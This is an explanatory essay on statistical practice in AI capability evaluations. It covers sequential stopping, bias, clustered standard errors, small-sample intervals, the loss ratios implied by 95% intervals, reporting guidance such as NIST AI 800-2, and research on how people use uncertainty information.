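An evaluator who keeps checking an ordinary confidence interval and stops at the first favourable result will often be wrong. In a simulated leaderboard where the players were equally good, Li and colleagues found that this practice produced a false winner 61% of the time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends *confidence sequences*, which are intervals wide enough to keep their stated coverage however often the evaluator checks them. Pilditch explains that a developer who relies on a posterior doesn't need this correction, because the posterior depends on the data and the prior, not on the reason for stopping. The prior and the statistical model still have to be sound.

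Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested a program that stops an evaluation once an uncertainty interval is narrow enough. Across nine evaluations, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item, it would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97%, and the average score would have differed from the full result by 0.6 percentage points. The reduction would be smaller for shorter evaluations. The program stops less readily when a model's success rate is below 1%, because stopping early could miss a rare success.

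For these evaluations, Pilditch set the program to stop at a 97% interval 5 points wide. For a success rate near 50%, an interval that narrow requires about 1,900 independent answers, far more than the 150 worth buying at $1,000 each in the running example. Pilditch distinguishes this approach from rules that stop when the evidence favours one choice strongly enough, which suit a release decision better. A fixed width makes more sense when many people will use the score for different purposes.

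Staged testing saves the most work when few cases are close to the decision boundary. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports that establishing which of 395 models were in the top three on MMLU took only 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far from the boundary. With only the twenty best models, it took 31%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shorter evaluations, warns that separating close models may require almost the whole benchmark. It also notes that testing in stages takes longer than running everything at once, which matters to a developer with a release date.

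### Where bias limits useful precision

Suppose the developer with linear payoffs thinks that the 100-item test may be biased in either direction, with a standard deviation of 5 points. This possible bias lowers the test's value from $592,000 to $435,000. Adding 300 items would raise the value by about $112,000, while removing the uncertainty about bias would raise it by $157,000. If each item costs $1,000, the extra items would cost more than they add, but an audit that removed the uncertainty for less than $157,000 would be worthwhile. If the developer couldn't reduce the bias, the best test length would fall from about 150 items to about 115.

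In Khosravi and Huo's problem, a judge can change the best assignment by favouring one model, but not by being equally lenient toward every model. When they allowed for judging errors as large as those they measured in real data, the evidence was enough to identify the best assignment in only 1 of 210 cases.

Schultzberg gives an example in which a change truly improves the share of good answers by 2 percentage points. If the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version, the measured share falls by a quarter of a point. Testing more items would only make the developer more confident that the change had made the product worse. People could reveal the judge's error by marking a sample of answers from both versions.

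As a rough guide, once the standard error is half the likely bias, adding more items would reduce the typical total error by at most about 11%. With a likely bias of 5 points, the developer in the running example would reach that point at 400 items.

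## What to report alongside a score

A developer has to decide what to publish besides the score. A risk-neutral reader with linear payoffs needs only enough information to work out a posterior mean. A risk-averse reader also needs the spread, as does a risk-neutral reader who thinks harm accelerates as capability increases. A reader who faces fixed losses at a threshold needs the probability that true capability is above it.

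Suppose two developers each report a score of 44%, one from 44 successes on 100 items and the other from 11 on 25. The standard errors are again about 5 and 10 points, and the prior is the same as in the running example.

| | 44 of 100 | 11 of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 43.2 | 42 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Chance that true capability exceeds 50 | 6.4% | 13% |
| Risk-neutral reader, linear payoffs | Release | Release |
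| Risk-averse reader (g = 0.4), linear payoffs | Release | Restrict |
| Risk-neutral reader, loss ratio of 10 | Release | Restrict |

The last two readers are right to treat the systems differently, but they couldn't do so if both reports gave only "44%".

It is safer for a developer to publish the raw score and its standard error, and to state the prior next to any posterior. If the developer published its posterior mean instead, readers might apply the prior twice. For example, a regulator who took the second system's 42 for a raw score and shrank it again would get 41. Readers may also have different priors from the developer's.

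An average can also hide differences that matter to an attacker. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that accuracy doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. Suppose one system always breaks into the same half of the targets in a test, while another has a 50% chance against each target on every try, so both average 50%. With five independent tries at each target, an attacker would get into half of them with the first system and 97% with the second. To show the difference, the evaluator has to run each item several times and publish the results by item.

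### Calculating the standard error

Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, along with the number of questions. The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

The simple formula for the standard error assumes that the items are independent. When they come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, Miller adds a term for the correlation within groups:

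clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items in the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts every such pair in both orders. If a model tends to pass or fail whole groups, most of the products are positive and the standard error rises. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The correction nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, but made little difference on RACE-H, another reading test.

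If the 100 items in the running example came in 25 groups of four, and the system always passed or failed a whole group, the standard error would be 10 points instead of 5, and the long test would be no more informative than the short one.

If a model attempts each question several times, the evaluator should average the attempts at each question first, then calculate the standard error from those averages. Treating every attempt as independent can make the standard error too small. In Miller's example with 100 questions and ten attempts at each, it would give a standard error of 1.6 points instead of 3.2.

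For a comparison between two systems that took the same test, the standard error of the gap is

√(a² + b² − 2rab)

where a and b are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the systems' scores across questions. If a and b are both 5, the gap has a standard error of 7.1 points when r is zero and 5 when r is 0.5. Readers can't work this out from two separately published intervals, so Miller recommends publishing the differences and the correlation too.

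Checking whether two scores' intervals overlap, as some readers do, is too strict a test of whether the scores differ. If the scores are independent and each has a standard error of 5 points, a gap of 13.9 points is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 19.6 points.

Miller applies the paired method to two imaginary models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon's lead in mathematics is statistically significant, while Miller treats Dreadnought's leads in coding and multilingual mathematics as indistinguishable from noise. A customer still shouldn't ignore those leads. Dreadnought's multilingual lead is 2.7 points with a standard error of 1.7. Under a *flat prior*, which treats every value as equally likely beforehand, Dreadnought has a 94% chance of being the better model on questions of that kind. A risk-neutral customer with nothing to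 lose by switching should act on the best estimate, whether or not the lead is statistically significant.

A report of "no significant difference" should also state the smallest difference the test was likely to detect. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 13 points. Asking each question ten times lowers the detectable gap to 7.5 points. A developer who asked each question only once and found no significant increase in a dangerous capability could easily have missed an increase of 8 points.

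### Intervals for small tests

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four test lengths, from 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

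With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so it missed about 1.5 times as often as it should. It did worse on shorter tests. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for independent questions. The *Wilson interval* includes every true rate θ for which the observed rate p is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that θ itself would imply:

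|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

The other is a Bayesian interval. With a flat prior and x successes in n attempts, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

Suppose a system fails all 25 attempts at an attack. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as it did for the 520 harmless answers, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For the Wilson interval, setting p to zero and solving for θ gives an upper end of 1.96²/(25 + 1.96²), or 13.3%. The table shows the upper end of each 95% interval after a run of failures. It includes the "exact" interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too wide in general.

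| Method | 0 of 10 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wilson | 27.8% | 13.3% | 3.7% |
| Exact | 30.8% | 13.7% | 3.6% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 28.5% | 13.2% | 3.6% |

The choice among the last three methods hardly matters here. The usual formula is also adequate for scores near the middle of the scale. For 11 successes in 25, it gives an interval of 25% to 63%, compared with 27% to 63% from the Wilson method.

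If the developer considers the system dangerous when its true success rate exceeds 10%, the flat prior gives a probability of danger of 0.9²⁶, or 6.5%, after 25 failures in a row. That is low enough to justify release at a loss ratio of 10, but not at 19. Three more failures would lower the probability to 4.7%, which is low enough for both. A loss ratio of 100 would require 43 failures in a row in total. Someone who relied on the zero-width interval would release the system after 5 failures just as they would after 25.

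The simulations favour the Bayesian interval somewhat, because they drew the true rates from the same flat distribution the interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that its coverage was generally at least as good as the usual method's. When they simulated small tests with groups of related questions, Miller's clustered standard errors also produced intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage.

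### The value judgement in a 95% interval

A developer with a correctly calculated interval still needs a rule for deciding when to restrict a system. Suppose the developer restricts a system whenever a two-sided 95% interval reaches the threshold. Under a flat prior and normal error, a system whose interval just reaches the threshold has a 2.5% chance of being above it. Under the loss-ratio rule, the developer restricts when that chance exceeds 1/(1 + L), which equals 2.5% when L is 39. By using the interval, the developer has therefore treated a wrong release as 39 times as bad as a wrong restriction.

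| Restrict if this interval reaches the threshold | Highest acceptable chance of danger | Implied loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error either side (68%) | 15.9% | 5.3 |
| 90% | 5% | 19 |
| 95% | 2.5% | 39 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 199 |

The ratio reverses for a regulator who acts only when the whole interval is above the threshold, as it does with guarded rejection. The 95% convention doesn't make either ratio appropriate for a dangerous AI system.

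The implied ratio also changes with the prior. In the running example, the 95% rule implies a loss ratio of about 71 on the long test and 54 on the short one. If the developer expected the next system to be around 50 instead of 40, with the same standard deviation, the ratios would fall to about 24 and 11. By following the rule, the developer would then accept a 4% chance of danger on the long test or 8% on the short one, even though it had more reason to worry about the system.

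A developer could state the loss ratio and the prior, and release the system only if the resulting probability of danger is low enough. If it doesn't want to choose a loss ratio for everyone, it can publish the whole posterior distribution and let readers apply their own.

The best argument for a fixed convention is that it is harder to manipulate. Suppose the developer whose system succeeded on 11 of 25 items has a loss ratio of 10, so the 13% chance of danger is above its limit of 9.1%. If it decided after seeing the score that the prior mean should have been 35, the chance would fall to 6.9% and it could release the system. Lowering the loss ratio to 6 would also permit release. A rule based on the 95% interval prevents this, because 44 ± 19.6 includes 50 whatever the developer believes.

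But a developer can manipulate intervals too, for example by treating related items as independent. It seems better to require developers to commit to a prior and a loss ratio before testing and publish the 95% interval afterwards, so that outsiders can compare systems on a common basis.

### Guidance and practice

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

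The draft identifies two sources of random variation, the model's varying answers and the choice of test items. It also warns that a statistical analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format, which can add random or systematic variation. In their comment, the Princeton researchers asked NIST to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures as well as averages. This would help readers with high loss ratios, because a test average counts a harmless failure and a disastrous one equally.

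The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited NIST's draft in its guidance in July 2026, which suggests that NIST hadn't issued a final version by then. The Network advises evaluators to check whether a test has enough items for its purpose, but its guidance doesn't cover how to interpret the results. An evaluator could follow that advice without helping a regulator decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

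Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, cites a finding that only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks ran any statistical test. When AI companies do show error bars, the bars usually extend one standard error either side of the score, often without a clear label. Arawjo objects that viewers tend to treat such a bar as almost certain to contain the true value, when the probability is only about 68%. If a regulator restricts any system whose bar reaches the threshold, switching from 95% bars to one-standard-error bars would lower the implied loss ratio from 39 to about 5.

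Most of Arawjo's examples are general benchmarks, and only the METR example shows 95% intervals. Reports on dangerous-capability tests have similar gaps. For instance, Anthropic gave no intervals for its trials of how much Claude Opus 4.5 could help with biological attacks, so readers couldn't calculate the chance that the model was above the preset limit.

### Whether people decide better when they see uncertainty

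All this assumes that decision-makers can use the extra information. The most relevant experiments involve weather forecasts, including those in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012). *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) describes three experiments in which participants managed a road maintenance company. In each of 120 trials, they saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to pay for salt. If they didn't salt the roads and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a much larger penalty. They learned the actual temperature after each decision, and their earnings depended on their results.

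Deciding whether to salt a road before a possible freeze is similar to a release decision with unequal losses. If the penalty for leaving a road unsalted in a freeze were ten times the cost of salting, for example, a risk-neutral manager should salt whenever the chance of freezing exceeds 10%. A forecast of 34°F, two degrees above freezing, isn't enough to decide, because the chance of freezing also depends on the forecast error. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, that chance is about 25% and the manager should salt, but with a standard deviation of 1 degree it is about 2% and the manager shouldn't.

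Some participants saw only the single temperature. Others also saw an estimate of the uncertainty, a recommendation on whether to salt, or both. Those who saw the uncertainty trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions overall, though they still fell short of the best possible choices. They salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't. When forecasts became less accurate, participants grew reluctant to act, but less so if they had seen the uncertainty.

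Recommendations alone were no better than the single temperature, and adding them to the uncertainty estimates did not help further. If this carries over to AI, a developer who reports only that a system "does not meet the threshold" helps readers less than one who reports a 6% chance that it does.

The developer's wording of the result could also affect the decision. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same certain option was worded as "400 people will die", 22% chose it. A board that appears risk-averse when it reads about the benefits of a release might therefore gamble when it reads about the losses from a restriction.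 Reporting both the chance that the system is safe and the chance that it is dangerous might reduce this effect. LeClerc also notes that people sometimes treat probabilities near zero as no risk at all, which would be a serious mistake for a reader with a loss ratio of 100.

Chart design can help too. Arawjo describes experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) in which people drew more accurate conclusions from error bars that fade out than from ones with sharp ends. Sharp ends tend to make viewers see every value as either inside or outside the margin of error. A fading bar might stop a regulator from treating an interval that ends at 49 very differently from one that ends at 51.

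The weather experiments may not transfer fully to AI evaluations. Participants made 120 decisions and soon learned the result of each, whereas a regulator makes far fewer and may never learn whether a system it restricted was dangerous. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) also notes that some people may benefit more than others from probabilistic forecasts.

The kind of uncertainty also differs, because tomorrow's temperature hasn't happened yet, while a system's capability is a present fact that nobody has measured exactly. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, found no systematic research on how communicating the second kind affects decisions. It cites scattered results, including Tversky and Shafir's finding that students who didn't know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book a holiday than students who knew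 their result, and were willing to pay a small sum to postpone the decision. A regulator that sees a wide interval might likewise ask for another test, even when no likely result would change its choice.
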